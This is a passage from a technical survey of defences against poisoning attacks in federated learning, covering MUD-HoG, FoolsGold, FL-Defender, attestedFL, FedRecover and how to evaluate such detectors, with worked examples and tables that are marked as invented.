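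MUD-HoG assumes that attackers are a minority and that they attack in every round. Suppose a sign flipper sends the honest update $u$ in two of every three rounds and $-u$ in the third. Its short history is $(u + u - u)/3 = u/3$, which points in the honest direction, so the server accepts it. This attacker slows training without reversing it. If it sent $-3u$ instead of $-u$, its short history would be $-u/3$ and the server would detect it. Gupta and colleagues defer attackers with changing behaviour to future work, and they did not design MUD-HoG to detect backdoors, in which a trigger activates the attack.

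### Why label flippers look honest to themselves

A label flipper's updates are as consistent as an honest worker's, which is why KeTS misses it. The difference is in what the worker is training toward. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022), in *FL-Defender*, explain where it shows up. In a typical classifier, each class has its own output, and the error signal for that output is

$$\delta_i = p_i - y_i$$

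where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Training changes each output in the opposite direction to its error signal.

Suppose the model gives an image of a 1 a probability of 0.7 for "1" and 0.2 for "7". For an honest worker, the error signals are −0.3 and 0.2, so training makes "1" more likely and "7" less likely. For an attacker who labels the image 7, the signals are 0.7 and −0.8, so training does the reverse. The two workers still label images of every other digit the same way. The attack therefore shows most clearly in the output-layer weights for those two classes, while in earlier layers its effect is mixed with features that all the classes share.

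The server can detect this disagreement only by comparing workers. A single round may be too noisy, so the server can add up each worker's updates or similarity scores over many rounds and compare the totals. We call this accumulated peer comparison.

### Four workers over 30 rounds

Suppose four workers train a large model for 30 rounds. Each worker's update has a part that stays the same and a part that is new random noise in every round. The constant parts affect only three weights:

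| Worker | Constant part | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (2, 2, 1) | 1 |
| D, honest with unusual data | (−1, 2, 2) | 1 |
| N, honest with noisy data | (2, 2, 1) | 6 |
| F, label flipper | (2, −1, 2) | 1 |

All the constant parts have length 3. The second weight helps the model tell 1s from 7s, so F lowers it and the honest workers raise it. The noise is spread over many other weights, so different workers' noise vectors are almost at right angles to each other.

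The next table gives the expected cosine similarities. The last column compares each worker to G, a second label flipper with the same constant part and amount of noise as F.

| Worker | Its own successive updates | Short history, compared with A's | Long history, compared with A's | Long history, compared with G's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.90 | – | – | 0.44 |
| D, unusual data | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
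| N, noisy data | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| F, label flipper | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

Under self-comparison, N looks suspicious and F does not. Most of N's noise cancels out in its long history, which shows that N has the same aim as A. But the long histories can't separate D from F, since both have a similarity of 0.44 to A. If MUD-HoG ran k-means on these four long histories, separating D from the rest would work exactly as well as separating F.

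The second label flipper changes this because F and G have nearly identical long histories, while D's resembles neither. The best k-means split now puts F and G in one group and the three honest workers in the other, so MUD-HoG correctly excludes F and G as the smaller group.

A server that flags only workers with similar accumulated histories would miss an attacker that sends new random numbers every round, because its history resembles no other worker's. Comparing that attacker's updates with its own earlier ones would give a cosine similarity near 0. A server that uses both comparisons can catch the random attacker and the colluding label flippers, but it still has to avoid excluding N for its noise.

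### FoolsGold and the problem of honest workers who agree

*The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) introduced FoolsGold to stop sybils, multiple false workers controlled by one attacker. It assumes that sybils with a shared aim send updates that are more alike than those of honest workers.

The server adds up each worker's past updates and finds the cosine similarity between every pair of sums. A worker's weight starts at 1 minus its highest similarity to anyone else. To protect honest workers that happen to resemble a sybil, the server first reduces a similarity if the other worker has an even closer match elsewhere. It then divides all the weights by the largest one and applies

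$$\ln\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} + 0.5$$

to each weight $\alpha_j$, limiting the result to between 0 and 1. Weights below about 0.38 become 0, and weights above about 0.62 become 1.

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding a different digit. Plain averaging failed once more than one sybil (a worker controlled by the attacker) relabelled 1s as 7s, because only one honest worker had any 1s. FoolsGold still worked with nine sybils, and with 990 in another test. It was weakest against a single attacker, because it identifies attackers by how similar their updates are to each other.

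Most of these experiments didn't use the accumulated history. Fung and colleagues tested it separately, with very noisy updates from workers training on one example at a time, and found that using the history stopped attacks that succeeded without it. Sybils can exploit the history by checking how similar their own updates are and poisoning only when the similarity is low. But an attacker whose sybils poison in only a quarter of the rounds needs four times as many of them for the same influence.

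FoolsGold also fails in the example with A, D, N, F and G. It correctly gives F and G a weight of 0, but it also gives 0 to the ordinary workers, A and N, because their similarity is 0.94. Only D, the unusual worker, keeps its influence. Peer comparison usually has the opposite problem of excluding the unusual worker. If all the workers were honest and equally similar, dividing by the largest weight would restore all their weights to 1.

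Comparing every pair of workers also takes computation that grows with the square of the number of workers, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out. With 10,000 workers, there are about 50 million pairs, whereas MUD-HoG compares each worker with a median and so needs only 10,000 comparisons per test.

### FL-Defender and similarity to a centre

FL-Defender looks for workers that differ from the centre of the federation. In each round, the server calculates the cosine similarities between all the workers' output-layer updates. It compresses each worker's list of similarities into two numbers and takes the median of these pairs as the centre. It then measures how similar each worker is to the centre and adds the result to that worker's running total, so the history is one number per worker.

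Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer tested it on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers. Four attackers relabelled dogs as cats, and the table shows how many dogs the global model still recognised.

| Method | IID, no attack | IID, 4 attackers | Non-IID, no attack | Non-IID, 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 63.6% | 44.0% | 66.7% | 44.2% |
| FoolsGold | 67.6% | 63.0% | 52.9% | 51.1% |
| FL-Defender | 67.6% | 65.1% | 66.2% | 58.1% |

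FoolsGold and FL-Defender both helped under attack, but with no attackers and non-IID data, FoolsGold scored almost 14 percentage points lower than plain averaging. It may have been penalising honest workers with similar data, a weakness that Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer criticise. FL-Defender avoided most of that loss. Backdoors were harder to stop, and none of the methods did well against them on the non-IID version of CIFAR-10.

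FL-Defender assumes that at most 20% of the workers are malicious, yet it gives a weight of 0 to every worker whose total is below the first quartile. With 20 workers, it normally excludes five, even if nobody is attacking. This reduced accuracy on dogs only slightly, probably because other workers had pictures of dogs too. A hospital with the only examples of a disease could be excluded every time, because its total keeps falling further behind the others.

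The running total also depends on how often a worker takes part. A worker that joins half as many rounds has about half the total, whether or not it is honest, so the server should divide the total by the number of rounds the worker joined. MUD-HoG's long history needs the same correction before clustering.

### A lone worker with wrong labels

None of these methods can reliably separate D from F if F has no partner. *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows why a worker's loss isn't enough to tell them apart either. Loss is high on rare data because the global model has seen too little of it, and on mislabelled data because the model's correct answers count as mistakes.

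One method combines the loss with a dispersion score, which ignores the labels and measures the distance between the model's internal representations of different groups of examples. If the groups are well separated, the model can probably handle the data. Rare data should have a high loss and a low dispersion score, while mislabelled data should have a loss that is too high for its dispersion score. The server uses both numbers to sort workers into three groups. Workers with mislabelled data either drop out or train only on examples that the model classifies confidently, using the model's answers as labels.

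This could help a server recognise the hospital with the rare disease. But each worker calculates its own loss and dispersion score, so an attacker can report the numbers an honest worker would have. The method is therefore better suited to detecting accidental mislabelling than deliberate attacks.

A worker with good data can also harm the others. *FairRFL* (Augello, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes selfish workers that alter the training process to pull the global model toward their own data. Their updates may point in the same direction as an honest worker's updates from unusual data, and differ mainly in size.

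## Combining the signals and deciding whom to exclude

Every test described so far wrongly flags some honest workers, and the server repeats the tests every round, so even rare mistakes add up. One failed test may justify leaving that round's update out of the average, but it isn't enough to expel the worker.

### The procedure from start to finish

The steps below come from several different methods, so anyone who combines them this way has to test the combination.

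1. In every round, the server records who took part, the global model it sent out, the learning rate, the number of local steps, and whatever part of each submission the tests need.
2. During the warm-up, it judges nobody and combines the updates with a robust rule such as the median.
3. After the warm-up, it computes the signals for every worker with enough recent submissions. It skips any signal that no longer works, such as the convergence rate once most workers' distances have levelled off.
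4. It combines each worker's signals into one verdict for the round.
5. It leaves flagged submissions out of the round and combines the rest with the robust rule. It bars a worker for longer only if the flags keep coming.
6. A person reviews the barred workers and decides whether to readmit them and whether the global model needs repair.

The right warm-up length depends on the method. *FLDetector* starts evaluating workers at round 50, much later than attestedFL did on MNIST, and averages its suspicion scores over 10 rounds.

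### One failure, a majority or a total score

attestedFL includes a worker in the average only if it passes all three tests in that round. In the pseudocode of *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, every worker starts each round as unreliable and has to pass again. Earlier verdicts don't count.

The argument for such a strict rule is that some attacks show up in only one test. A sign flipper that keeps its updates to a normal length passes the distance and angle tests. Only the held-out test can catch it, so majority voting would keep it in. Majority voting would have caught the attacker in the targeted attack on MNIST, where the angle and held-out tests flagged it and the convergence test missed it.

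Al Mallah and colleagues compared the strict rule with each test alone, but not with a vote or a weighted score. In the travel experiment, the three tests raised accuracy by an average of 41%, 45% and 43% when used alone, and by 50% when used together. Any single test provided most of the benefit, probably because the one or two attackers were easy to spot.

A weighted score adds up a worker's test results instead of counting how many tests the worker fails. Suppose each test measures how many standard deviations a worker is on the suspicious side of the honest average, and honest scores are independent and normally distributed. To make the comparison fair, the limits in this table are set so that every rule flags 2% of honest workers per round. The total weights all three tests equally.

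| Scores on the three tests | Any score above 2.47 | Two scores above 1.38 | Total above 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3 | exclude | keep | keep |
| 1.5, 1.5, 0 | keep | exclude | keep |
| 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | keep | keep | exclude |

Each rule catches a worker that the other two miss. The strict rule seems the best starting point, since sign flipping and several other attacks leave clear evidence in only one signal. A total score also lets an attacker offset a bad result with good ones. A worker with scores of −2, −2 and 5 totals only 1, so the server keeps it. Counting negative scores as 0 prevents this, but the server then has to recalculate the limit. Choosing the weights is also difficult, because weights chosen by simulating attacks will be suited to those attacks.

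### How false alarms add up

Now suppose that each of three independent tests wrongly flags 2% of honest workers per round, and that one failure is enough. An honest worker passes all three with probability

$$0.98^3 = 0.941$$

so the server excludes 5.9% of honest workers each round. With 50 honest workers, that is about three submissions per round, which most federations could afford to lose. But the chance of getting through 50 rounds without a flag is only $0.941^{50}$, or 4.8%. About 95% of honest workers are flagged at least once, so a server that expelled workers at the first flag would have almost nobody left.

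Requiring several flagged rounds in a row helps a lot:

| Evidence required | Honest workers who meet it within 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| One flagged round | 95% |
| Two in a row | 15% |
| Three in a row | about 1% |

These figures assume that flags in different rounds are independent, which is rarely true. When a test uses a sliding window, consecutive results depend on mostly the same data. Two consecutive ten-round averages, for example, share nine of their ten values. If the noise in those values is independent and the limit flags 2% of honest workers, an honest worker that fails the test in one round has a nearly 60% chance of failing it again in the next. Unusual data has a longer-lasting effect, because the hospital with the rare disease has the same patients in every round.

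Suppose the overall rate is still 5.9%, but a flagged worker has a 50% chance of another flag in the next round. The share of honest workers with three flagged rounds in a row then rises from 1% to about 31%. Counting only verdicts from separate windows reduces the effect of overlapping windows but can't remove the effect of unusual data, and with ten-round windows, three such verdicts take 30 rounds.

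Correlation between the tests also affects how many honest workers are excluded. If all three tests always flagged the same 2% of honest workers, both the strict rule and a majority vote would exclude 2% per round. If the tests were independent, the strict rule would exclude 5.9% and a majority vote would exclude 0.12%.

Waiting for more evidence gives an attacker more time. The next table shows the average wait, assuming the tests flag an attacker independently in each round with the same probability.

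| Chance of a flag in each round | Rounds until the first flag | Rounds until three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 14 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 51 |

Excluding workers after three flags in a row works well against obvious attackers but badly against subtle ones. An attacker that behaves well in every third round may never get three in a row. Excluding workers after five flags in any ten consecutive rounds would catch this attacker if the server flagged every attack, since it would collect at least six. If flags are independent, fewer than 1% of honest workers would meet this five-flag threshold within 50 rounds.

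The server can drop each flagged submission immediately and apply a stricter standard when deciding whether to bar the worker. If the tests flag 80% of an attacker's submissions, only 20% of its false updates get through before that decision.

### Where to set the limit

A fixed threshold is the simplest choice, and it makes the verdict on a worker independent of how many others are malicious. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* uses fixed thresholds for changes in a worker's reported loss in its method, FL-LTD, and leaves adaptive thresholds to future work. But someone has to choose a fixed threshold, and it can stop working as training progresses. In an earlier example, an honest worker's cosine similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.14 as training settled. A limit of 0.5 would have worked at first but later flagged every honest worker whose similarity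 fell the same way.

To choose a limit, the server's operator can simulate a federation of honest workers with a similar model and similarly varied data, and find the score that only 2% of them exceed at each stage of training. The limit's accuracy depends on how closely the simulation matches the real federation. The operator can instead base the limit on each worker's own early scores, which allows for unusual data, but if a worker attacks from the first round, its limit will be based on scores from the attack.

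Limits based on the other workers' scores adjust automatically. Suppose four honest workers have suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and six attackers have scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0.

| Rule | Whom the server flags |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 0.5 | the six attackers |
| More than 4 × 1.4826 × MAD above the median | nobody |
| Two clusters, flag the smaller one | the four honest workers |
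| Two clusters, flag the one with higher scores | the six attackers |

The attackers have moved the median to 0.8 and the limit to 1.99, so none of them stands out. Clustering separates the two groups perfectly, but the server still has to decide which group is malicious. Flagging the smaller group, as in STAR-FL, assumes an honest majority. FLDetector flags the group with higher scores, which works here. But its scores depend on a Hessian estimated from the combined gradients, which a malicious majority would have influenced.

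This weakens attestedFL's claim to need no upper bound on the number of attackers. A worker must pass all three tests, so the verdict depends on the group if any one test does, and the convergence test does because of its four-standard-deviation rule. The claim is easier to defend for the angle and held-out tests with fixed limits, although attackers can still affect both by damaging the global model.

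### Dropping, barring and letting workers back

attestedFL's response is mild, because it drops only the current submission and judges the worker again in the next round. Al Mallah and colleagues argue that this still forces an attacker to limit how often it attacks through any one worker. But the limit applies only within the window. Once the bad rounds have dropped out of the worker's history, the attacker can start again.

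Lowering a worker's weight is milder still. In MUD-HoG, Gupta and colleagues halve the weight of unreliable workers, and FL-LTD reduces a flagged worker's weight until several rounds pass without a new flag. This approach suits workers that the server suspects of having poor data. The server also needs to cap the length of updates, because an attacker could otherwise offset the lower weight by sending a longer update.

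Barring a worker for a fixed time stops it from attacking again right away, but if the evidence is weak, it can make honest workers miss many rounds. The table shows the share of rounds an honest worker misses because of ten-round bars, at the earlier false-alarm rate of 5.9%.

| When the server bars a worker | Independent flags | Half of flags repeat in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| After every flag | 38% | 25% |
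| After three in a row | 0.2% | 7% |

Permanent removal is the riskiest response because mistakes accumulate for as long as training lasts. If the server expels workers after three flagged rounds in a row, it loses about 9% of honest workers over 500 rounds when flags are independent between rounds, and 98% when half of the flags repeat in the next round. KeTS runs a similar risk because its trust scores never rise. FLDetector's server removes flagged workers and restarts training without them, so the false alarms that Dou and colleagues measured would have removed a third to a half of the workers from a federation with no attackers.

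An excluded worker needs a way to show that it has improved. The server can keep sending it the global model and score the updates it returns without adding them to the model. If a hospital has replaced its scanner or corrected its labels, the server should start a new history, since the old one describes different data. An attacker can also behave well while excluded, so the server could double the length of each new exclusion. After four exclusions of 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds, the attacker would have been excluded for 150 rounds in total.

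Permanent removal makes more sense after a person has looked at the evidence. This is practical with 20 hospitals, because someone can call the hospital and ask what changed, but not with thousands of phones, where the server has to rely on temporary exclusion.

### Repairing the global model

Excluding an attacker doesn't undo the damage it has already done to the model. Later training by honest workers may repair some of that damage, but a backdoor can survive it, and testing accuracy on ordinary data won't reveal the backdoor.

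To undo the damage, the server could return to a global model saved before the attack, but as *FedRecover* points out, it may not know when the attack began. The first flag comes some time after the start. In the earlier example with a 25-round window, an attacker needed 13 malicious rounds before its expected average reached the limit, so a first flag in round 81 suggests that the attack began around round 69. A subtler attack flagged in the same round would have started earlier. If the worker was malicious from the beginning, only the initial model is clean.

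Retraining from that initial model without the excluded workers is the safest option but requires the most computation. FedRecover instead estimates most of the honest workers' updates. With the default settings, the workers compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last 5. The server also requests a real update when an estimate is suspiciously large. Without those extra requests, a worker would train in about 220 of 2,000 rounds.

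In one test on MNIST, 40 of 100 workers planted a backdoor that succeeded every time, even though the server used the trimmed mean. Retraining and FedRecover both brought the attack success rate down to 1% with a test error of 7%, and FedRecover saved the workers 88% of the work on average. Replaying the stored honest updates without correcting them gave a model little better than random guessing. Using one Hessian for all workers, as FLDetector does, could be just as bad, so an estimate good enough to rank workers by suspicion may still be too inaccurate to train a model.

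FedRecover's accuracy stayed close to that of retraining when the detector missed up to half of the attackers or wrongly excluded up to half of the honest workers, except under plain averaging with at least 40% of the attackers missed. FedRecover therefore handles detection errors about as well as retraining does, but the errors may still be harmful. Excluding half the honest workers does little harm on MNIST, where the remaining workers have plenty of similar digits. It would do much more harm if one of the excluded workers had the only images of a rare disease.

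FedRecover also needs a complete history. It estimates that storing this history for a million workers that each join 100 rounds would take about 100 TB, even with ResNet-20, which is much smaller than ResNet-18. attestedFL keeps only each worker's previous local model, so a server that stores only that can't use FedRecover afterwards. The operator has to decide before training starts whether this kind of repair is worth the storage. The stored updates are also a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server later.

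*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise called Crab. The server stores updates only from the rounds in which the global model changed most, and only from the workers that contributed most to those changes. Keeping half the rounds and half the workers would reduce 45 TB of updates to about 11 TB. After detection, the server estimates how strongly the excluded workers affected each saved global model. It then starts recovery from the latest model for which this estimate is below a threshold.

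Jiang and colleagues report faster recovery and lower memory use than earlier methods. Their method's weakness is that the server chooses what to store before it knows which workers are malicious. If an attacker makes small changes to the model over many rounds, the stored history may contain little evidence of them, and a damaged model could look clean.

If the server has enough clean data, it can instead train the damaged model further on that data. On MNIST, this method needed about 1,000 examples to match FedRecover, and it worked much worse when the examples had a different mix of classes from the workers' data. A held-out set of 87 trips would probably be too small.

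Some attacks are discovered only after training. Jia and colleagues argue that defences during training aren't enough, so they developed FLForensics, which traces the malicious workers afterwards, starting from an input that the finished model misclassified. FLForensics classified all or nearly all workers correctly in every experiment. A version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged at least 8 honest workers on CIFAR-10, so one bad prediction isn't enough to identify the malicious workers. Tracing also can't begin until someone notices the wrong prediction.

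### Why the average still needs protection

A history-based detector needs several rounds of evidence, and under plain averaging a single attacker could ruin the global model before the detector has enough. A robust aggregation rule limits the damage in each round while the detector collects evidence.

The detector also makes the robust rule more effective. Suppose 8 of 20 workers are malicious and all send values that are too high. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 20% removes four values at each end, so four of the 12 remaining values are malicious. If the detector has already removed six attackers, only two of the remaining 14 workers are malicious. The trimmed mean now drops two values at each end, including both malicious ones. This is why the server combines FLDetector with the median or the trimmed mean, even though the detector's theory assumes plain averaging.

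Al Mallah and colleagues likewise present attestedFL as an addition to Multi-Krum and FoolsGold, meant to protect against untargeted attacks without interfering with either defense. Multi-Krum can fail against colluding attackers, and FoolsGold can fail against a single attacker.

The combination can still fail the hospital with the rare disease, because even if the detector correctly keeps the hospital, its unusual updates may have little effect on the median. Bucketing can help. The operator should also check how much each accepted worker contributes to the global model, because a worker can pass every test and still have almost no influence.

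## How attestedFL was tested, and what a sound test needs

Most of the evidence for attestedFL is the accuracy of the final global model. In the experiments in *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, some workers attack the federation and the server runs one or more of the three tests. The global model ends up more accurate than it would have without the tests, often by a large margin. But accuracy doesn't show which workers the server excluded. In the experiments on standard image datasets, every worker had a copy of the same training set, so the server could have excluded most of the honest workers without losing any data.

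### Nine workers in Montréal

In the travel experiment, nine workers trained on 321 Montréal trips, about 36 each if they shared them equally, and Al Mallah and colleagues tested the global model on 87 others. One or two of the workers began to attack in round 30, 130 or 190.

The average gains mentioned earlier were 41% for the convergence test, 45% for the angle test, 43% for the held-out test and 50% for all three together.

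These percentages could be gains in percentage points or gains relative to the starting accuracy. If an attack leaves a model with 40% accuracy and a defence raises it to 60%, the gain is 20 percentage points, or 50% of the starting value. A gain of 50 points would take the same model to 90%. We can't tell which kind of gain an average describes without the starting accuracy, so it's unsafe to compare these figures with gains that other papers give in points.

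The ranking of the three tests is also uncertain. With only 87 trips, each trip accounts for 1.15 points. If the gains are in points, the best and worst single tests differ by three or four trips, and running all three tests adds about four more. If the gains are relative, the differences are even smaller. The earlier standard error of 4.3 points applies here too, and averaging over several attacks doesn't remove it if the test trips are the same each time. The experiment is good evidence that each test helped, but not that the angle test helped most.

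The test is also weak evidence that attestedFL needs no upper bound on the number of attackers, because at most two of the nine workers were attackers.

### Images, timing and fifty workers

The MNIST figures are easier to interpret because they are final accuracies. The global model reached 98.5% with the convergence test alone, 75.7% with the angle test and 97.1% with the held-out test. On the 10,000 test images, that is 150, 2,430 and 290 mistakes. The convergence and held-out results are about normal for this dataset, so those two tests must have stopped nearly all of the damage.

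The angle test may have performed poorly because the server missed attackers or because it excluded honest workers. It probably missed attackers, since excluding honest workers does little harm when they all have the same images. Missed attackers would also be consistent with the weakness of comparing complete local models instead of updates, as the test's formula does.

On CIFAR-10, the model reached 53.4% accuracy with all three tests. Random guessing would give 10%, so the model had learned something, but the result is hard to interpret without the same network's accuracy when there is no attack. In the KeTS experiments, plain averaging without an attack reached 63% on CIFAR-10, though with different settings.

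Al Mallah and colleagues also varied the timing of the attacks. Some attackers were malicious throughout, some started late, and some alternated between honest and malicious rounds. With the held-out test alone, the accuracy gains ranged from 7% to 67%. A small gain doesn't necessarily mean the test failed. If an attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 84%, even a perfect detector can recover only 6 points, a relative gain of 7%.

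The convergence test raised accuracy by only 1% against a targeted attack. According to Al Mallah and colleagues, such an attacker's distance follows a steady course, whereas the test looks for workers whose distance never settles. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, and the attack success rate would be more informative.

In the largest federation tested, which had 50 workers, attestedFL raised accuracy by 64.9% but made each round take 2.8 times as long. According to the abstract, removing unreliable workers makes training converge faster. With rounds that long, training finishes sooner only if it needs less than about 36% as many rounds as it would without attestedFL.

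The slowdown might be much smaller in practice. Suppose a simulated round takes 10 seconds without the tests and 28 seconds with them. If hospitals need ten minutes to train and send their models, the extra 18 seconds would lengthen a round by only 3%. The extra time would matter more in a large federation, since the server has to test every local model.

Four of these gains (1%, 7%, 64.9% and 67%) lie outside the range of 12% to 58% in the preprint's abstract, so anyone citing attestedFL should cite a particular experiment.

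### What accuracy leaves out

Al Mallah and colleagues don't report what share of attackers the server detected or what share of honest workers it wrongly flagged. This omission is more serious because they gave every worker the same training set. Suppose ten honest workers each have all 60,000 MNIST training images, and the server wrongly excludes nine of them. The tenth still trains on every image, so the model's accuracy barely changes. If each worker instead had images of a different digit, excluding one would lower the model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and excluding nine would leave it able to recognise only one digit.

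The main reason to compare workers with their own past is that honest workers may have unusual data. In this test none did, because all the workers shared one training set. Detecting malicious workers by comparing workers with one another would also have been easy.

The preprint doesn't directly compare attestedFL with such a server or with any other defence. That comparison matters because older methods also handle random submissions, the clearest case of a worker that isn't training. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, reports that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median are effective against random updates. To justify adding attestedFL to Multi-Krum or FoolsGold, Al Mallah and colleagues would need to show that the combination does better than the older method alone.

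These weaknesses are common. In *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning. About 30% used only MNIST, on which models resist poisoning unusually well, and 40% used simplistic attacks. attestedFL's experiments avoid the first problem by including CIFAR-10 and the travel data. Zhang and colleagues add that researchers usually evaluate defences in isolation, with few attacks and inconsistent settings.

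### The journal version and the vehicle study

The abstract of the 2023 journal version gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or comparison with another defence. Its restriction to small and medium-sized federations fits the experiments, which used at most 50 workers.

Badu-Marfo and colleagues tried the three tests on a new task, predicting traffic speeds on 223 road links in downtown Toronto, with five workers and three attacks. In the static attack, one worker sends random weights in every round. In the pretence attack, a worker trains honestly for a set number of rounds, then sends false weights. The randomised attack is the same as the pretence attack, but with attackers chosen at random. The researchers judged each test by how smoothly the global model's error fell, and summarised the results in single words.

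| Attack | Convergence | Angle | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | good | strong | weak |
| Pretence | strong | weak | good |
| Randomised pretence | strong | weak | good |

The held-out test failed against the static attack, which confirms that the test can miss a worker whose accuracy was never good. When an attacker trains honestly first, its accuracy drops once it starts attacking, and the test can detect that drop. This would explain why the test worked against the pretence attack. It would also explain the high accuracy on MNIST if the attackers there had trained honestly before they attacked.

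The angle test's weak result is harder to explain. A switch from honest training to random weights should change a worker's direction sharply, yet the global model's error kept jumping up. The server may have missed some of the false submissions or excluded honest workers. Badu-Marfo and colleagues don't give detection or false-alarm rates, which would have settled the question. They also don't compare attestedFL with another defence, and they leave open the best threshold for the convergence test.

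The attestedFL paper did not test all three checks together, although its algorithm requires a worker to pass every one. At least one check worked well against each attack, so the combination might stop all three attacks. But it would also combine the false alarms from all three checks.

The traffic experiment could have been a good test of partial participation if its workers had been vehicles, which drive in and out of the area. In the design, vehicles are the workers and roadside units only pass on their models, but the experiment used the stationary roadside units as workers.

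### Attackers who know the detector

Like other detectors, attestedFL can be less effective against attackers who know how it works. Al Mallah and colleagues argue that an attacker has to restrain itself to evade the tests, which limits the damage it can do. This is plausible, but their data don't show it. The experiments with late and alternating attacks come closest, but they measure how much accuracy the server recovered, not how much harm an attacker could do while passing every test.

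To check the reply, a researcher would compare the accuracy lost to attackers that the server never flags with the accuracy lost to the same number of attackers when there is no detector. If the first loss is much smaller, the detector is useful even when it catches nobody. In their own tests, Khan and colleagues assume, as most papers on defences do, that the attacker knows how the server combines updates. *FLShield* (2023) reports tests of a defence against two attacks designed to defeat it.

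### Choosing what to run

A sound test needs at least four servers, all with the same workers, data and random seeds. The first uses plain averaging. The second uses a robust rule such as the median, and the third adds the detector to that rule, so the difference between the second and third is the detector's contribution. The fourth is an oracle, a server that is given a list of the malicious workers and excludes exactly those. *FLShield* likewise uses plain averaging to show the damage without a defense and an oracle as the target.

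The runs should cover these conditions:

- **No attack:** everyone is honest, and training continues well after accuracy has levelled off, because several history tests produce more false alarms late in training.
- **Data:** IID data, two or more degrees of non-IID data, and a case in which only a few workers have any examples of one class.
- **Participation:** every worker in every round, then perhaps 20% and 1% of workers per round.
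- **Honest workers with poor data:** some have blurred images, wrong labels or very few examples.
- **Attacks:** fabricated updates, sign flipping and training on poisoned data, with attackers that start at once, start late or attack only in some rounds.

Testing every combination of settings takes too long. Four ways of dividing the data, three participation rates and four attack schedules give 48 combinations, or 960 training runs if each is repeated 20 times. Starting from one standard case and changing one setting at a time takes nine combinations and 180 runs. This can miss problems that appear only when two difficulties coincide, so it's worth adding a few of the hardest pairs of settings, such as attacks in every third round when workers also miss most rounds.

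The operator should choose the thresholds in separate runs and then keep them fixed. The data for measuring final accuracy must also be separate from the server's held-out set, because the server has already used that set to decide which local models to accept.

### Counting workers, waiting times and harm

A sound test should report detection and false-alarm rates per worker as well as per submission. In the earlier calculation, a server that flagged 5.9% of honest submissions flagged 95% of honest workers at least once in 50 rounds.

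Small experiments can't establish a low false-alarm rate. If the server flags none of $n$ honest workers, and the workers are independent, the true rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at 95% confidence. For eight honest workers, as in the travel experiment with one attacker, that is 31%. For 600 it is 0.5%. Workers in the same federation aren't fully independent, because they all receive the same global model, so the 600 should come from many runs with different random seeds and different divisions of the data.

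The waiting time is the number of rounds between an attacker's first malicious submission and its exclusion. Suppose the server catches three of five attackers, after 2, 3 and 4 rounds, and never catches the other two. The average for the three it caught is 3 rounds, which ignores the two worst failures. The median over all five is 4 rounds. If the server misses more than half of the attackers, there is no median, and evaluators should report that.

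*Dynamic behavior assessment protocol for secure Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) reports experiments in which participants rated one another without a central server and took at most two rounds to eliminate those whose behaviour changed, even when these made up 40% of the total. The elimination time needs a false-alarm rate beside it, because a method can also eliminate malicious participants quickly by eliminating honest ones with them.

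Harm before detection is the largest gap in model accuracy between training with the detector and training with the oracle. It is measured from the first malicious submission until the server has excluded all the attackers, or until training ends if it never does. For targeted attacks, the researcher should compare attack success rates instead of accuracy.

Harm can also outlast the attack. To measure how long it lasts, *FL-WBC* (2021) introduces "attack mitigation rounds", the number of rounds until the model's confidence in the attacker's chosen mistake falls below 50% or the mistake becomes rarer than ordinary errors.

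### Reading a table of results

The figures in the next two tables are invented. They describe 50 workers that train for 200 rounds, with 20 repeats of each run. Forty workers are honest. Of these, 30 have ordinary data, five have the only examples of one class, and five have blurred images. The other ten are attackers, except in the run without an attack, where they train honestly on ordinary data. The first table gives the share of each group that the server excludes.

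| Run (invented figures) | Attackers | Ordinary | Rare class | Blurred images | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 2% | 10% | 20% | – |
| Attack in every round | 98% | 2% | 8% | 18% | 4 rounds |
| The same, with strongly non-IID data | 95% | 9% | 62% | 35% | 5 rounds |
| Attack from round 150 | 90% | 3% | 10% | 20% | 12 rounds |
| Attack in every third round | 40% | 2% | 9% | 19% | none |
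| Workers join 10% of rounds | 30% | 1% | 4% | 8% | none |

The second table gives the global model's accuracy. To save space, it leaves out the server that uses only a robust rule.

| Run (invented figures) | Plain averaging | Detector | Oracle | Largest gap before detection | Rare class: detector / oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 89% | 90% | – | 78% / 82% |
| Attack in every round | 55% | 88% | 89% | 6 points | 78% / 81% |
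| The same, with strongly non-IID data | 48% | 79% | 84% | 9 points | 31% / 74% |
| Attack from round 150 | 61% | 85% | 89% | 14 points | 77% / 81% |
| Attack in every third round | 78% | 81% | 89% | 11 points | 66% / 80% |
| Workers join 10% of rounds | 56% | 60% | 89% | 31 points | 45% / 80% |

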